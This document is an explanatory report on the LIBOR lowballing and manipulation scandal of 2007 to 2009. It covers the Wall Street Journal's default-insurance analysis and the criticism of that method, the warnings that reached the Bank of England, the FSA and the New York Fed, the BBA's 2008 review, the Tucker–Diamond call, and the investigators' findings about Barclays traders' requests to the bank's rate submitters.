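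LIBOR and the cost of default insurance tended to move together until late January. Then fears of bank failures pushed insurance prices up, while LIBOR drifted down. Over the whole period, three-month and six-month dollar LIBOR were about 25 basis points below the rates that the insurance market implied.

### The banks with the widest gaps

An extract from *Study Casts Doubt on Key Rate* (2008) shows that the gap was wider for Citigroup, the German bank WestLB, the British bank HBOS, JPMorgan Chase and UBS than for the other eleven banks. Citigroup, Peng's employer, had the widest gap, and the analysis came out seven weeks after his note.

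Accounts differ on the size of Citigroup's gap. The Columbia Journalism Review's summary that morning, *Opening Bell* (2008), gives 0.83 percentage points, while Fortune's *Barclays the biggest Libor liar* (2012) gives 0.87. The Journal's own wording, as quoted in the blog post *Gleaned from Wikipedia.com* (2008), is "about 0.87 percentage point", so 0.87 is the better figure. Fortune also reports a gap of 0.30 points for Barclays. Since Barclays was among the other eleven, the gaps for WestLB, HBOS, JPMorgan and UBS must have been larger than 0.30.

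WestLB reported the same borrowing costs as Credit Suisse, although prices for default insurance (credit default swaps, or CDS) implied that WestLB was twice as likely to default. This is better evidence than the gap between any one bank's reported rate and the rate implied by its CDS price, because it does not depend on choosing the right risk-free rate. Even if CDS prices exaggerated the danger at every bank, a lender who believed WestLB was riskier would have charged it more. Duffie judged the panel's three-month submissions "far too similar to be believed".

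For UBS, the reporters could compare LIBOR submissions with a rate closer to that of a real loan. In mid-April the bank was paying 12 basis points more on its commercial paper, which is short-term unsecured debt sold to investors, than it was submitting to LIBOR. On 21 May a Journal reporter asked UBS why. The Department of Justice found that the bank's staff had drafted an answer internally, saying that "the whole street was doing the same" and that UBS had not wanted to be an outlier. UBS gave the newspaper no comment.

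A Bloomberg article published the same day as the Journal's analysis also pointed to UBS. Between July 2007 and mid-April 2008, the cost of insuring the bank's debt rose by more than 900%, yet its dollar submissions were below its rivals' on 85% of days. This matches the instruction to err on the low side, which investigators later learned had covered most of this period. Bloomberg also quoted Tim Bond, a strategist at Barclays, who said that banks routinely misstated their borrowing costs.

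Mollenkamp and Whitehouse wrote that their analysis "doesn't prove that banks are lying or manipulating Libor", and they offered innocent explanations for the gap. Banks had cut back so far on loans to one another of three months or more that any estimate involved guesswork. Some banks had plenty of customer deposits, and American banks could borrow cheaply from the Federal Reserve, so both needed the interbank market less.

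The reporters calculated that, if the gap was real, borrowers and others who paid interest at dollar LIBOR had saved $45 billion in the first four months of 2008, on nearly $90 trillion of loans and contracts. Those due to receive the interest lost the same amount. The $45 billion is equivalent to an average error of 15 basis points over the four months.

### Was default insurance a fair yardstick?

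Salmon replied the day the analysis appeared. He wrote that the finance blog Alea and JPMorgan did not believe it either, though JPMorgan was one of the five banks the article singled out. He mainly objected that the method assumed a neat relationship between default insurance and actual lending when the two markets were no longer moving together. Banks lend to one another through long-standing relationships. Citigroup's usual lenders might have trusted it more than insurance traders did, or might have reasoned that if Citigroup failed, they would face bigger problems than the loss of one loan.

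CDS contracts and LIBOR loans also differ in length. Michaud and Upper note that the standard CDS contract covers five years, whereas a LIBOR loan lasts a year at most. A bank may have a fair chance of failing within five years and still be a safe borrower for the next few months.

Later evidence supports this objection as it applies to the size of the gaps. UBS's commercial paper implied that its submissions were about 12 basis points too low in April 2008, while the CDS method put the gap at more than 30. Brokers and bank funding desks had told Cheun and Raskin that many panel banks were bidding for money at up to 25 basis points above their own same-day submissions for the same loan length. The Journal's panel-wide average gap was therefore near the top of what people in the market reported, and its gap for Citigroup was far above it.

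Other estimates for Citigroup vary widely. Fortune compares the Journal's estimate with one from a 2010 study that UCLA economist Snider co-wrote and another from analysts at the Japanese bank Nomura.

| Estimate | Period | Citigroup's understatement, basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Snider and his co-author, using another bank rate | August 2007 – August 2008 | 12 |
| The Journal, using CDS prices | January – April 2008 | 87 |
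| Nomura, using its own approximation | August 2007 – May 2010 | about 150 |

The difference in periods probably doesn't explain a twelvefold difference. The ranking of banks also depends on the method. Snider's study ranked Royal Bank of Canada first, ahead of Citigroup, and the bank replied that its submissions were low because it was one of the healthiest on the panel. An outsider with only CDS prices could not have told a dishonest bank from one that its lenders trusted. Still, Citigroup's submissions were too low by all three methods, and Salmon was wrong about the direction of the error.

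### The missing calm years

Salmon found it suspicious that the Journal's online chart started in August 2007, just as the crisis began. He quoted a calculation that applied the Journal's method to earlier dates. Before the crisis, LIBOR was less than 10 basis points above the rate on overnight index swaps, which is close to risk-free. Suppose it was 8 basis points above, and that insuring against a typical bank's default cost 12 basis points a year (both figures are invented). Subtracting the insurance premium from LIBOR then gives a "risk-free" rate 4 basis points below the swap rate, which makes little sense. Equivalently, adding the premium to the swap rate would have made LIBOR look 4 basis points too low in a quiet market, when banks had little reason to understate their borrowing costs.

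This criticism was fair. Testing the method on calm years would have shown how large a gap it produced when nothing was wrong, and readers could have subtracted that gap from the 25 basis points. The Journal had a partial answer, because the two measures had moved together until late January, and a constant error in the method could not have made them diverge suddenly. A change in the insurance market could have done so, however.

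Later evidence points to a different weakness in the method, which detected a worsening of the problem but gave no clear sign of when it began. UBS's managers issued their instruction to err on the low side in August 2007, and Barclays was lowballing by that November, but the Journal's two measures were still moving together in those months.

### Why not look at commercial paper?

Salmon asked why the reporters had chosen an indirect calculation from insurance prices when banks actually borrowed money every day by selling commercial paper. He suspected that commercial paper "wouldn't give them the answer that they're looking for".

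He was right that commercial paper rates were the better measure, because they show what a bank actually pays for unsecured money. But he overlooked that the Journal had used them for UBS, and his guess about the answer was wrong, at least for that bank. On 10 April, the day of Peng's note, a UBS derivatives trader asked why the bank was not submitting 2.81%, the rate it was paying on three-month commercial paper. The head of the department responsible for the bank's funding agreed that it should. The trader replied that senior managers would be furious if UBS had the highest figure on the panel. UBS's adviser had suggested 2.695% that day, and when the trader asked whether the bank could raise money at that rate, the adviser told him to "forget it".

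It is less certain how far this applied to the rest of the panel. On 22 April, after the two-day jump, UBS's funding staff wrote that only one other bank was still submitting a rate below the one it offered on its own short-term debt. Comparing every panel bank's submissions with its commercial paper rates might therefore have cleared several banks by late April, and separated them from UBS much better than CDS prices did. This test would also have been imperfect, because investors other than banks buy commercial paper, while LIBOR was meant to measure what banks would charge one another.

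### Would banks keep up a costly lie?

Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, raised another doubt in the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. He said banks had little reason to report low rates for long, because they would be borrowing at the true rate and lending at a discount. This is correct for a bank that mostly lends at LIBOR and borrows elsewhere, but Youle's estimates suggest that most of the panel gained from a low rate.

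Some managers were prepared to lose money to protect their bank's reputation, whereas Siegel assumed that a bank would put its interest income first. According to the August 2007 email that set UBS's policy, low submissions would protect the bank's reputation, and the effect on its trading profits was a "secondary priority for now".

Investors who later sued the panel banks argued that the articles of April and May 2008 had been mere speculation, and that the BBA had denied there was a problem. Buchwald rejected this argument. She ruled that the articles did not need to prove manipulation, because by 29 May 2008 they had given any ordinary investor good reason to think that LIBOR was probably artificial. Investors could themselves also have compared each bank's submissions with its CDS prices. Those who had bought Eurodollar futures before 29 May had therefore missed the two-year deadline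 for suing over them.

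## What did central banks and regulators know in 2007 and 2008?

Officials in London read in October 2007 that banks were keeping their dollar LIBOR submissions too low, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York heard much the same that autumn. In March and April 2008, Barclays employees told both the British regulator and the New York Fed that their own bank was doing it. The officials pressed the BBA to tighten its procedures, but did not ask for the banks' records until the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, took an interest. Nearly all the warnings were about banks submitting low rates, and officials heard that traders might be influencing submissions only as a possibility.

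### Reports from the money markets

The fullest record is the *Internal Audit report* (2013) of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British banks until that year. After Barclays settled with regulators in 2012, it gave Parliament a list of 13 occasions on which it had mentioned LIBOR to the FSA. The FSA's chairman then asked internal auditors what else staff had heard. They searched 17 million documents and emails, read the roughly 97,000 that contained the letters "IBOR", and interviewed 20 current and former staff. They found 74 sets of communications that mentioned lowballing or that a reader could have taken that way, including 26 with direct references.

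| Period | Sets of communications |
|---|---|
| September – December 2007 | 14 |
| January – March 2008 | 15 |
| April – 25 June 2008 | 20 |
| 26 June 2008 – May 2009 | 25 |

Most of the early warnings came from the Bank of England, which sent the FSA daily notes on market conditions. On 1 October 2007 the Bank reported that dollar LIBOR looked too low because many European banks were paying more than that to borrow. The next day it wrote of LIBOR rates that, according to several contacts, "banks are keeping them low". By early December it was also reporting that banks did this because they feared bad publicity if they stood out from the rest.

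Bankers raised concerns about LIBOR on 15 November 2007, at a Bank of England committee on the sterling money markets chaired by Paul Tucker, then the Bank's head of markets. According to the minutes, several members thought LIBOR had been below the rates at which banks were actually lending, and the BBA's representative described its quality checks. ForexLive's *Tucker Says No Government Minister Leaned On Him Over Libor* reported that Tucker told MPs in 2012 he had attributed this to thin trading and had not taken it to imply dishonesty.

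His reading was reasonable for some of the early reports. When lenders are nervous, they charge weak banks much more than strong ones. A weak bank outside the panel might pay 20 basis points above LIBOR and conclude that the fixing was false, even if every panel bank had told the truth. But this difference in borrowing costs cannot explain reports that banks were understating their rates to avoid attention.

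Barclays's compliance department called the FSA on 6 December 2007 to raise concerns about other banks' dollar submissions. An FSA supervisor referred it to an October 2002 newsletter, in which the FSA had already warned that banks might commit market abuse if they colluded to move LIBOR to benefit their futures positions. The supervisor did not pursue Barclays's complaint because the caller had not named a bank.

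### What Barclays said about itself

On 27 March 2008, during a routine call about Barclays' funding, a manager at the bank told the Financial Services Authority (FSA) that others had picked on Barclays in 2007 for submitting higher rates than its rivals. The manager said that banks, "including ourselves", were now going to keep their heads down. The FSA's summary of the call, which went to its chairman and chief executive, included comments that LIBOR was too low but omitted the manager's remark about Barclays. On 17 April the same manager described Barclays as "not clean clean, but clean in principle", and the summary of that call also omitted the remark. The FSA's auditors considered these two calls the clearest signs in the files that a particular bank was lowballing.

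On 11 April 2008, a New York Fed analyst called a Barclays employee and asked how reliable LIBOR was, five days before the Wall Street Journal's first article on the subject. The New York Fed's *Unofficial Transcript* records the employee's answer as "we know that we're not posting um, an honest LIBOR".

The employee blamed press coverage of Barclays's earlier, higher submissions. The bank's share price had fallen after the Financial Times charted those submissions against other banks' figures. Barclays would have had to pay 8 to 10 basis points more than the fixing to borrow dollars from other banks for three months, and about 20 more to borrow them for a year. The employee had just read another firm's estimate that the gap was 20 to 30 basis points, the same range as in Peng's note the day before, and thought it too high for three-month loans. The problem was mostly confined to dollars.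 Some of the banks that most needed cash were submitting the lowest rates.

The analyst thought it bizarre that whoever collected the figures did not question the banks about them, but sympathized with Barclays's position: "You have to accept it. I understand".

### The New York Fed's response

By its own account, the New York Fed (2012) had received emails from Barclays about LIBOR since August 2007, and Barclays told it by phone in December that the rates were unrealistically low. In April 2008, immediately after a call with Barclays, a New York Fed analyst told senior managers that the bank had admitted under-reporting. Staff also reported in that day's weekly briefing, sent to senior officials at the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury, that banks were submitting low rates to avoid looking weak. Timothy Geithner, then the New York Fed's president, raised the subject with the heads of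 the other main American financial regulators on 1 May, and his staff briefed the Treasury in detail five days later.

The internal report of 20 May by Cheun and Raskin was more cautious. They knew of the brokers' reports that panel banks were bidding above their own submissions, that the BBA had received formal complaints, and that LIBOR tended to jump when its accuracy made the news. Beyond this, they wrote, it was "difficult to find convincing evidence of actual misreporting". There was little public data on the rates at which banks actually borrowed dollars in London, and lenders were treating banks so differently that one bank's rate was a poor guide to another's. Cheun and Raskin mentioned that banks might misreport to profit from their derivatives, but did not think this was the main reason for the recent figures.

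This was a fair summary of the public evidence, but it did not mention the Barclays call, which the New York Fed had known about for more than five weeks. The call was strong evidence about Barclays's own submissions, and the bank's borrowing records could have confirmed it. One employee's account could not establish how inaccurate the whole panel's submissions were.

### Geithner's recommendations

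Geithner discussed LIBOR with Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, at a meeting in Basel in early May 2008, and King asked for suggestions. Geithner sent him a two-page memo with six headings, *LIBOR recommendations* (Geithner, 2008). The memo was dated 27 May, but the first email may not have arrived, and he sent it again on 1 June. By then the BBA had announced the outcome of its review.

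The table sets the memo's proposals against LIBOR as it stood in 2012, when HM Treasury reviewed it.

| Proposal of May 2008 | LIBOR in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Publish best practice for choosing a figure, and possibly have auditors vouch for banks' rates | Guidance existed, but did not require banks to consider their actual loans |
| Enlarge the dollar panel and add American banks | 18 banks, up from 16 |
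| Add a second dollar fixing during New York trading hours | One fixing, in the London morning |
| State the size of loan the question refers to | Still "a reasonable market size" |
| Consider dropping loan lengths that banks seldom traded | Still fifteen lengths |
| If audits seem unlikely to suffice, stop naming banks whose figures fall outside the average | Every bank named on the day |

Only the last proposal dealt directly with the motive for lowballing. Each day the BBA would draw sixteen banks at random from a larger panel, discard the four highest and four lowest figures, and publish only the eight that it averaged. A bank's name could be missing because it had submitted a high figure, submitted a low one, or not been drawn.

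The memo did not say how large the panel should be. If it had 24 banks, then on any day eight would not be drawn, four would be excluded for quoting too high and four for quoting too low, and the other eight would have their quotes published. A typical bank would appear about one day in three, and if its position varied freely, it would have less than a 2% chance of being absent ten days in a row. A bank in serious trouble for weeks would therefore still have stood out by its absence, though readers could not have been sure whether its quotes were too high or too low. The method made little difference to accuracy in the New York Fed's simulations, where three-month rates differed from the real fixings by less than 0.2 basis points on average.

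### The BBA's review

When the BBA brought its LIBOR review forward in April 2008, a spokesman said the BBA did not think anyone had tried to manipulate the figures. On 28 April the BBA told the FSA that banks did not want it to "rock the markets" with major changes to the method, and its representative doubted that much would change.

On 30 May the BBA announced that it would strengthen oversight of LIBOR and publish the details later, but it left every panel unchanged. According to the Bank of England's *Timeline of Bank/Federal Reserve/BBA communications about BBA Libor Review in 2008*, King wrote the next day: "This seems wholly inadequate. What shall we do?" Tucker forwarded Geithner's memo to the BBA on 3 June, and over the following week the Bank, the New York Fed and the FSA all commented on drafts of a consultation paper. The BBA delayed the paper's release and added material to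 address the Federal Reserve's points. On 5 June the Bank told the BBA not to use the Bank's name in the paper, and noted that the FSA and the Federal Reserve took the same position.

The Irish Times' *Bank of England took more relaxed line on Libor than Fed* called the Bank more hands-off than the American authorities. The timeline only partly supports this, because the Bank worked extensively on the drafts. But its staff had also written a note in late May concluding that under-reporting did not explain dollar market prices well. The Bank was trying to improve a system without being convinced that banks were abusing it.

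On 22 May, FSA staff told the BBA that their main concern was that some banks were submitting rates that did not reflect what they paid to borrow. The staff wanted checks that could catch several banks submitting false figures together. One employee called the draft paper "poor in terms of recognising the real issue" and predicted that observers would think the BBA was avoiding it. In its reply to the BBA that day, the FSA called the proposed changes "a significant step".

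In its paper of 10 June, the BBA mainly tried to correct what it considered misunderstandings about LIBOR, though it accepted that a high submission could carry a stigma. In August it reported that respondents considered the rate fundamentally robust and accurate. In December it announced two subcommittees, one to oversee the fixing and one for general oversight, and a new disciplinary procedure. By then the FSA was fairly satisfied. The BBA expelled no bank, and its June paper did not say whether it had found any lowballing.

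The changes gave the BBA more ways to question a bank but did little to help it recognise a false figure or reduce the incentive to submit one.

### The Tucker–Diamond call

Barclays kept complaining about other banks as the crisis worsened. On 23 September 2008, eight days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, it told the FSA that dollar LIBOR was "nonsense". Because Barclays had turned down government support that autumn, officials watched its borrowing costs for signs that it could not manage alone.

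On 29 October Tucker called Bob Diamond, the head of Barclays's investment bank. In Diamond's note of the call, reprinted in International Business Times UK's *Barclays Libor Scandal*, Tucker says that senior figures in Whitehall, the British government's ministries, have been asking why Barclays is always near the top of the LIBOR range. Diamond asks him to pass on that other banks' submissions do not represent real transactions. The note ends with Tucker saying that Barclays does not always need to appear as high as it has recently.

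That last remark could refer to bidding less eagerly for cash, which may reduce what a bank pays and let it honestly submit a lower rate, or to submitting a lower rate while still paying the same, which would be lying. It is unclear from the note which Tucker meant, although he is also recorded there as telling Whitehall that "you have to pay what you have to pay", which is about the price of borrowing.

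Tucker told MPs in July 2012 that the line gave the wrong impression and that no minister had pressured him. He said he had made no note of the call because of the crisis, according to ForexLive. Diamond agreed that Tucker had not told him to change the submissions, City A.M.'s *Tucker keen to give his side of Libor phone call* reported. Diamond said Tucker was mainly warning him that people in Whitehall might take the high figures as a sign that Barclays could not fund itself.

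The Levy Economics Institute defended Tucker on similar grounds. It argued that the Bank needed to know whether Barclays was in trouble and should take government support, or was sound and should stop giving the market the opposite impression. But the Institute also took Tucker to be advising Barclays to submit the way the other banks did, and Diamond had just told him that those banks' figures were fictitious. Even on this sympathetic reading, following the advice would have made Barclays' submission less accurate.

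Jerry del Missier, the Barclays executive to whom Diamond relayed the message, told MPs that he had taken it as an instruction from the Bank of England and passed it down. In 2017 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast a recording of a call made on the day Diamond and Tucker spoke. On the call, a Barclays manager tells the bank's main dollar submitter that the British government and the Bank of England are putting very serious pressure on Barclays to lower its LIBOR submissions. The submitter objects that this would put the submissions below a realistic level.

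The recording is good evidence of what the submitter heard and of why the bank's figures were to come down, but weaker evidence of what Tucker said, because the message had passed through several people. The call also cannot explain how the lowballing started, since Barclays had been doing it since 2007. The House of Commons Treasury Committee relied on similar reasoning in August 2012. According to ForexLive's *UK TSC* (2012), the committee played down Tucker's part, suggested that attention to the call might be a distraction, and sharply criticised him only for failing to have a note made. It was harder on Diamond, whose evidence it called "at times highly selective".

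### Whose job was it?

The simplest defence of the officials is that LIBOR did not belong to any of them. The Bank of England's *Further information and correspondence in relation to the BBA Libor Review* (2012) argued that public authorities should not endorse or decide the outcome of a review of a private, unregulated system. It added that Geithner's memo alleged no wrongdoing, and that the New York Fed had never shown the Bank evidence of any. King told MPs the same, according to Central Banking's *NY Fed failed to share Libor low-balling fears with BoE, says King*.

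The released documents support King's account. The New York Fed sent the Bank of England its proposed remedies but did not mention the Barclays admission, the most persuasive reason for them. However, the Bank's own market notes had reported the practice since the previous autumn, and later the motive for it. The Bank replied that it had passed such rumours promptly to the FSA, according to Fox Business' *UK's FSA says failed to act fast enough on Libor*. It had, but in long general updates, without asking anyone to act.

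The New York Fed defended itself by pointing out that LIBOR was set in London, mostly by banks from outside the United States, and that it had identified the problem and pressed British authorities to fix it. But Randy Neugebauer, who chaired a congressional oversight subcommittee, wrote that the released papers showed the New York Fed had known that some banks were "not posting honest LIBOR rates" (ThinkAdvisor, *Congress Prods N.Y. Fed for More LIBOR Info*, 2012). The economist Johnson (2012) made a similar criticism, noting that serious concerns had reached the top of the Federal Reserve by early 2008. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, confirmed that he had learned of problems with LIBOR in April 2008.

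The FSA's position was less clear than its staff assumed, because submitting to LIBOR was not a regulated activity but the FSA's general principles of conduct applied to the banks that submitted. In April 2008 an employee in its enforcement division wrote that the FSA did supervise those banks. Another suggested visiting any bank whose submissions had risen sharply. Nobody followed this up, but the FSA later used those principles to fine Barclays, UBS and Royal Bank of Scotland.

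The CFTC had no more formal responsibility for LIBOR than the FSA did. It first contacted the FSA between 22 and 25 April 2008, after reading press reports. An FSA director doubted that the CFTC had any jurisdiction, and colleagues agreed to tell it that the FSA was talking to the BBA and was "not inviting them to participate". The CFTC returned in late June with the Journal's analysis of 29 May. It relied on a law against false reports affecting interstate commerce, which "in their view, includes the world", an FSA director wrote. FSA staff drafted a note about flaws in the Journal's method but apparently never sent it, and then helped the CFTC get information. The BBA took almost five months to answer the CFTC's request of September 2008. From that October, requests for information also went to panel banks.

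Unclear responsibility does explain why no agency felt obliged to investigate. It did not prevent one from doing so once it had decided to.

### Could they have proved it?

Officials had reasonable grounds to doubt the accusations. In March 2008, the Bank for International Settlements found little sign of manipulation. That October, the International Monetary Fund still considered dollar LIBOR an accurate measure of what a typical creditworthy bank paid to borrow.

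Regulators could look beyond public data to the banks' own records. In February 2008 an employee of the Financial Services Authority (FSA) calculated that one panel bank was paying about 5 basis points more for one-year dollars than it had submitted. The FSA's auditors pointed out that the calculation depended on fast-moving swap prices and confused the rate for borrowing with the rate for lending. The bank's records could have shown what it was actually paying. A director asked for a meeting about the employee's note, but the auditors found no evidence that the meeting took place. They judged that if the FSA had questioned individual banks between April and June 2008, its investigations might have finished several months sooner.

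In October 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) team supervising Barclays had four staff and half of a manager's time, and the agency was busy trying to keep banks from failing. *FSA Internal Audit review of LIBOR Management Response* (2013) accepted the auditors' findings but also raised the question of how much oversight is feasible. Limited staff and the banking crisis are good reasons for missing a hint buried in a long market report, but they are less convincing for the two Barclays calls, in which supervisors heard the admission themselves.

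### Sending complaints back to the banks' association

The FSA directed complainants to the BBA, whose members included the banks under suspicion. On 1 April 2008 a bank outside the panel emailed its FSA supervisor that LIBOR was at least 25 to 30 basis points below the rates available in the market, and suggested that the FSA investigate whether panel banks were profiting. An FSA employee said the implications were "massive" if anyone challenged the fairness of the fixings. On 2 May, after taking legal advice, the supervisor told the bank to raise the matter with the BBA.

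The BBA could warn banks or threaten to expel them, but it depended on them to produce the rate. ForexLive reported that the BBA had assured the Bank of England in 2008 that it would carry out reforms despite "vested interests". FSA staff wrote in May that the threat of expulsion might not be credible unless the BBA carried it out. Both organisations were reviewing the rate, but the auditors found no evidence that the FSA had discussed Barclays's statements with the BBA, or that the BBA had told the FSA anything about particular banks.

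### Did officials fear a higher LIBOR?

LIBOR would have been higher if banks had reported their borrowing costs honestly. A higher rate was unwelcome in 2008 because it would have raised payments on loans and mortgages, and because many people used LIBOR to judge whether banks were in danger. The Levy Economics Institute argued that officials considered stability too important to risk fixing LIBOR while markets were close to collapse, and that suspending the rate would have done more harm.

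The most direct evidence for this motive is a letter the FSA's chief executive wrote in January 2009, when the Office of Fair Trading, Britain's competition regulator, was considering an inquiry into LIBOR. The chief executive discouraged an inquiry "at the present time", partly because the BBA had just made changes, but "more importantly" because announcing an investigation might affect financial stability. The letter did not mention that the FSA was already helping the CFTC to investigate. The FSA did not normally disclose a foreign agency's request for help without that agency's permission, and the auditors found no document showing that anyone had considered asking the CFTC for it.

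The auditors also asked whether staff or managers had deliberately ignored lowballing to protect stability. Managers denied it in interviews, and the auditors, who worked for the FSA themselves, wrote that they could not put themselves "back in the mindset of the time". The letter proves that stability counted against a new inquiry by January 2009. The auditors' files contain no comparable document for the spring of 2008, when Barclays made its admissions.

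## What did investigators find inside the banks?

Investigators found written proof both that traders had influenced submissions and that banks had lowballed them. At Barclays, they counted at least 257 requests from derivatives traders between 2005 and 2009 and heard recorded calls in which managers told submitters to lower their figures. Barclays settled in June 2012, more than seven years after the first of those requests. By April 2015, five more banks had settled, and the six had agreed to pay about $6.5 billion in total.

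### From a newspaper article to a joint investigation

One morning in April 2008, Vincent McGonagle, a senior enforcement manager at the CFTC, was reading the Wall Street Journal, according to a Bloomberg account reprinted in Pepperdine Law's *Vincent McGonagle (JD '88) featured in Bloomberg Business*. According to Bair (2012), in *Libor and the folly of deregulation*, an article about LIBOR in the newspaper led him to open an investigation, which he and his colleagues Gretchen Lowe and Anne Termine pursued for four years.

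Congress had put most privately traded derivatives, including LIBOR swaps, out of the CFTC's reach in 2000. McGonagle relied on a law against false reports about commodities, which American law defines broadly enough to include an interest rate. Bair calls this a loophole and notes that "a few" LIBOR derivatives traded on exchanges. One was the Eurodollar future, the largest interest-rate futures contract in the world, so the CFTC had more reason to be involved than she suggests.

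Gulino reported that the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, also credited a newspaper article, rather than the New York Fed, with prompting the CFTC's inquiry. Gensler said the inquiry began at least a month before Geithner briefed other regulators on LIBOR. But Geithner first raised LIBOR with them on 1 May, about two weeks after the Journal's first article, so Gensler probably overstated how much earlier the inquiry began.

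The article gave the CFTC a reason to ask questions, but little guide to the trading schemes that the lawyers went on to find.

The FSA began looking into manipulation in 2009, a year after the CFTC asked for its help, according to Financial Advisor's *CFTC to investigate whether benchmark was rigged*. The US Department of Justice, the FBI and the Securities and Exchange Commission also took part. When newspapers reported on the investigation in 2011, the Columbia Journalism Review asked what had taken the authorities so long. The Journal's sources dated the first informal inquiries to about 2010, but the FSA's files place the CFTC's first contact in April 2008, so the sources may have meant a later stage.

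### What the messages added

CFTC staff reviewed millions of pages of documents and emails, listened to many hours of recordings and interviewed witnesses around the world, according to *Remarks of Chairman Gary Gensler* (Gensler, 2012). Outsiders could see what a bank had submitted, but the messages also showed who had asked for a figure, why, and what the submitter would otherwise have chosen.

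On Friday, March 10, 2006, for example, a Barclays dollar trader asked the bank's submitter for a very low three-month figure on Monday, when futures contracts would settle. The trader wrote that about $80 billion of the desk's contracts would reset that day and that 4.90% or lower would be "fantastic". On Monday the submitter told a second trader that he was going for 4.90%, although 4.91% was "what I should be posting". The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) quotes these messages. According to the Department of Justice, Barclays submitted 4.90%, tied for the lowest figure on the panel.

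Barclays lied by one basis point by repeating the 4.90% it had submitted on Friday, so nobody outside the bank would have noticed. If the whole $80 billion was exposed in the same direction, each basis point on the fixing was worth $2 million over three months. The lie could have moved the fixing by at most an eighth of a basis point, so it was worth up to $250,000.

Traders also wrote down what they stood to lose. In September 2005 a supervising trader in New York said that the desk would lose $618,750 if the next day's fixing was 4.0325% instead of 4.0525%. Barclays then submitted 4.07%, the highest figure on the panel. In the same message, the trader put the loss at $154,687.50 for every quarter of a basis point, which would make the loss on that two-basis-point difference twice the first figure. The message is therefore better evidence of the trader's motive than of the exact sum at stake.

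### At least 257 requests

The Financial Services Authority counted the requests that Barclays traders had made to the bank's own submitters.

| Benchmark | Requests, at least | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar LIBOR | 173 | January 2005 – May 2009 |
| EURIBOR | 58 | September 2005 – May 2009 |
| Yen LIBOR | 26 | August 2006 – June 2009 |

These figures count requests for individual rates, so one message could count more than once. A message asking for a high three-month rate and a low six-month rate counted as two requests, and one that named no loan length usually counted as three. But the figures omit requests that traders made in person, which left no record. In February 2006, dollar traders made requests on 16 of the 20 days on which Barclays submitted rates.

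At least 14 traders took part, and they made little effort to hide it. One used to shout across the euro desk to check that nobody wanted the rate to go the other way. Others set calendar reminders. In March 2006 a trader told a manager by email that the desk influenced the bank's submissions to suit its own fixings, and the manager did nothing.

About a dozen of the requests about dollar LIBOR came from traders who had left Barclays for other firms. One of them wrote in October 2006 that an unchanged rate would make him "a dead man". Barclays lowered its submission by half a basis point, and he offered his former colleague a bottle of Bollinger champagne.

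The FSA checked whether submitters had complied with a sample of requests by comparing each one with Barclays' submissions that day and the day before, and with the bank's rank on the panel.

| | Requests checked | Consistent | Unclear | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar LIBOR | 111 | about 70% | 16% | 14% |
| EURIBOR | 42 | 86% | 2% | 12% |

This test is weaker than it looks because traders and submitters watched the same markets, so a trader might have asked for a move that was coming anyway. The FSA also gave no comparison with days without requests. The individual cases are more convincing. In December 2006 a trader asked for a low three-month rate for the following Monday, and a submitter set himself a reminder within seconds. Barclays's figure fell by half a basis point that Monday and went back up the next day.

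The submitters gave different accounts. One admitted moving his submissions by a basis point or two to help traders, but thought Barclays could still have borrowed at those rates. Another said market data could justify his submissions even on days when he might have considered a trader's request. A third denied considering the requests. A rate chosen for an improper reason could still fall within the range of plausible borrowing costs.

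The CFTC charged Barclays with attempted manipulation, which did not require proof that the published rate had moved. But the Department of Justice said, in a statement of facts that Barclays accepted as true, that the false submissions had affected the published rates "on some occasions". It did not say how often or by how much.

### Coordinating with other banks

Barclays traders also made at least 63 requests to traders at other firms, 56 of them about EURIBOR. In the most elaborate scheme, a senior euro trader at Barclays began building up futures positions in December 2006 that would gain if three-month EURIBOR was low on 19 March 2007, when the contracts settled. He told a trader at another bank that each basis point was worth €750,000 to him. He asked Barclays's own submitter for a low submission, and asked traders at four other panel banks to get low submissions from their colleagues.

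Afterwards he told one of them that "the trick is you must not do this alone". The next day he said he believed he had influenced five other banks, according to the CFTC.

False submissions alone may not have earned the trader much. Eisl and his co-authors estimated that three banks could move EURIBOR by an average of 0.12 basis points before the crisis, which at €750,000 a basis point comes to €90,000. But he also tried to influence the loan market. On 19 March, when he heard that a colleague was bidding for three-month cash, he contacted the colleague, and the bidding stopped. Fewer bids could lower the going rate, and honest submitters at other banks would then lower their figures too. A bank could therefore distort a benchmark through real transactions as well as false estimates.

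Some people outside the scheme noticed Barclays' low submission. A hedge fund trader complained that day that it was becoming dangerous to trade contracts settling on three-month EURIBOR, especially when Barclays submitted such a low rate. He could see the rate was odd, but he did not have the messages that explained it.

### Orders to stay with the pack

Barclays managers began asking for lower submissions in late August 2007, shortly before the September Bloomberg column that questioned the bank's health. They told submitters to keep the bank's "head below the parapet", and treasury managers said that staying within ten basis points of the other dollar banks would be enough. At times managers accepted the highest submission on the panel if the gap was small, and at other times they wanted Barclays in the middle.

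On Monday, March 17, 2008, after JPMorgan agreed to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, a manager confirmed to a submitter that Barclays should now submit the same dollar LIBOR rates as the rest of the market.

| Loan length | Friday 14 March | Monday 17 March | Banks with higher figures, Friday | Banks with higher figures, Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.78% | 2.55% | 1 | 8 |
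| Six months | 2.70% | 2.37% | 0 | 5 |
| One year | 2.63% | 2.17% | 0 | 7 |

Market rates may also have fallen over the weekend, so the change in rank is better evidence than the size of the cuts.

For one day in September 2008, the recordings make it possible to compare Barclays' submission with the rate at which it had actually borrowed. A submitter said he would submit 4.75% for one month because he had borrowed at that rate. After talking to a manager, he agreed to submit 4.50%. The next highest bank on the panel was another 50 basis points lower, so Barclays still looked like the weakest bank on the panel even though it was understating its borrowing cost.

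The two motives sometimes conflicted. In September 2007, when managers wanted low figures, a dollar submitter said that traders wanted a high three-month rate and that each basis point was worth a couple of million dollars to them. In February 2008, by contrast, a trader complained to his manager that the submitter had the highest figure of anyone and would not lower it enough. The manager told the trader to ask for a low figure.

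Barclays often lowered its submissions without changing the fixing. Between August 2007 and December 2008, its three-month dollar submission was still too high to be included in the average about 64% of the time. On those days, an honest, higher submission would also have been excluded. The CFTC found no evidence that managers ordered the reductions to influence the fixing.

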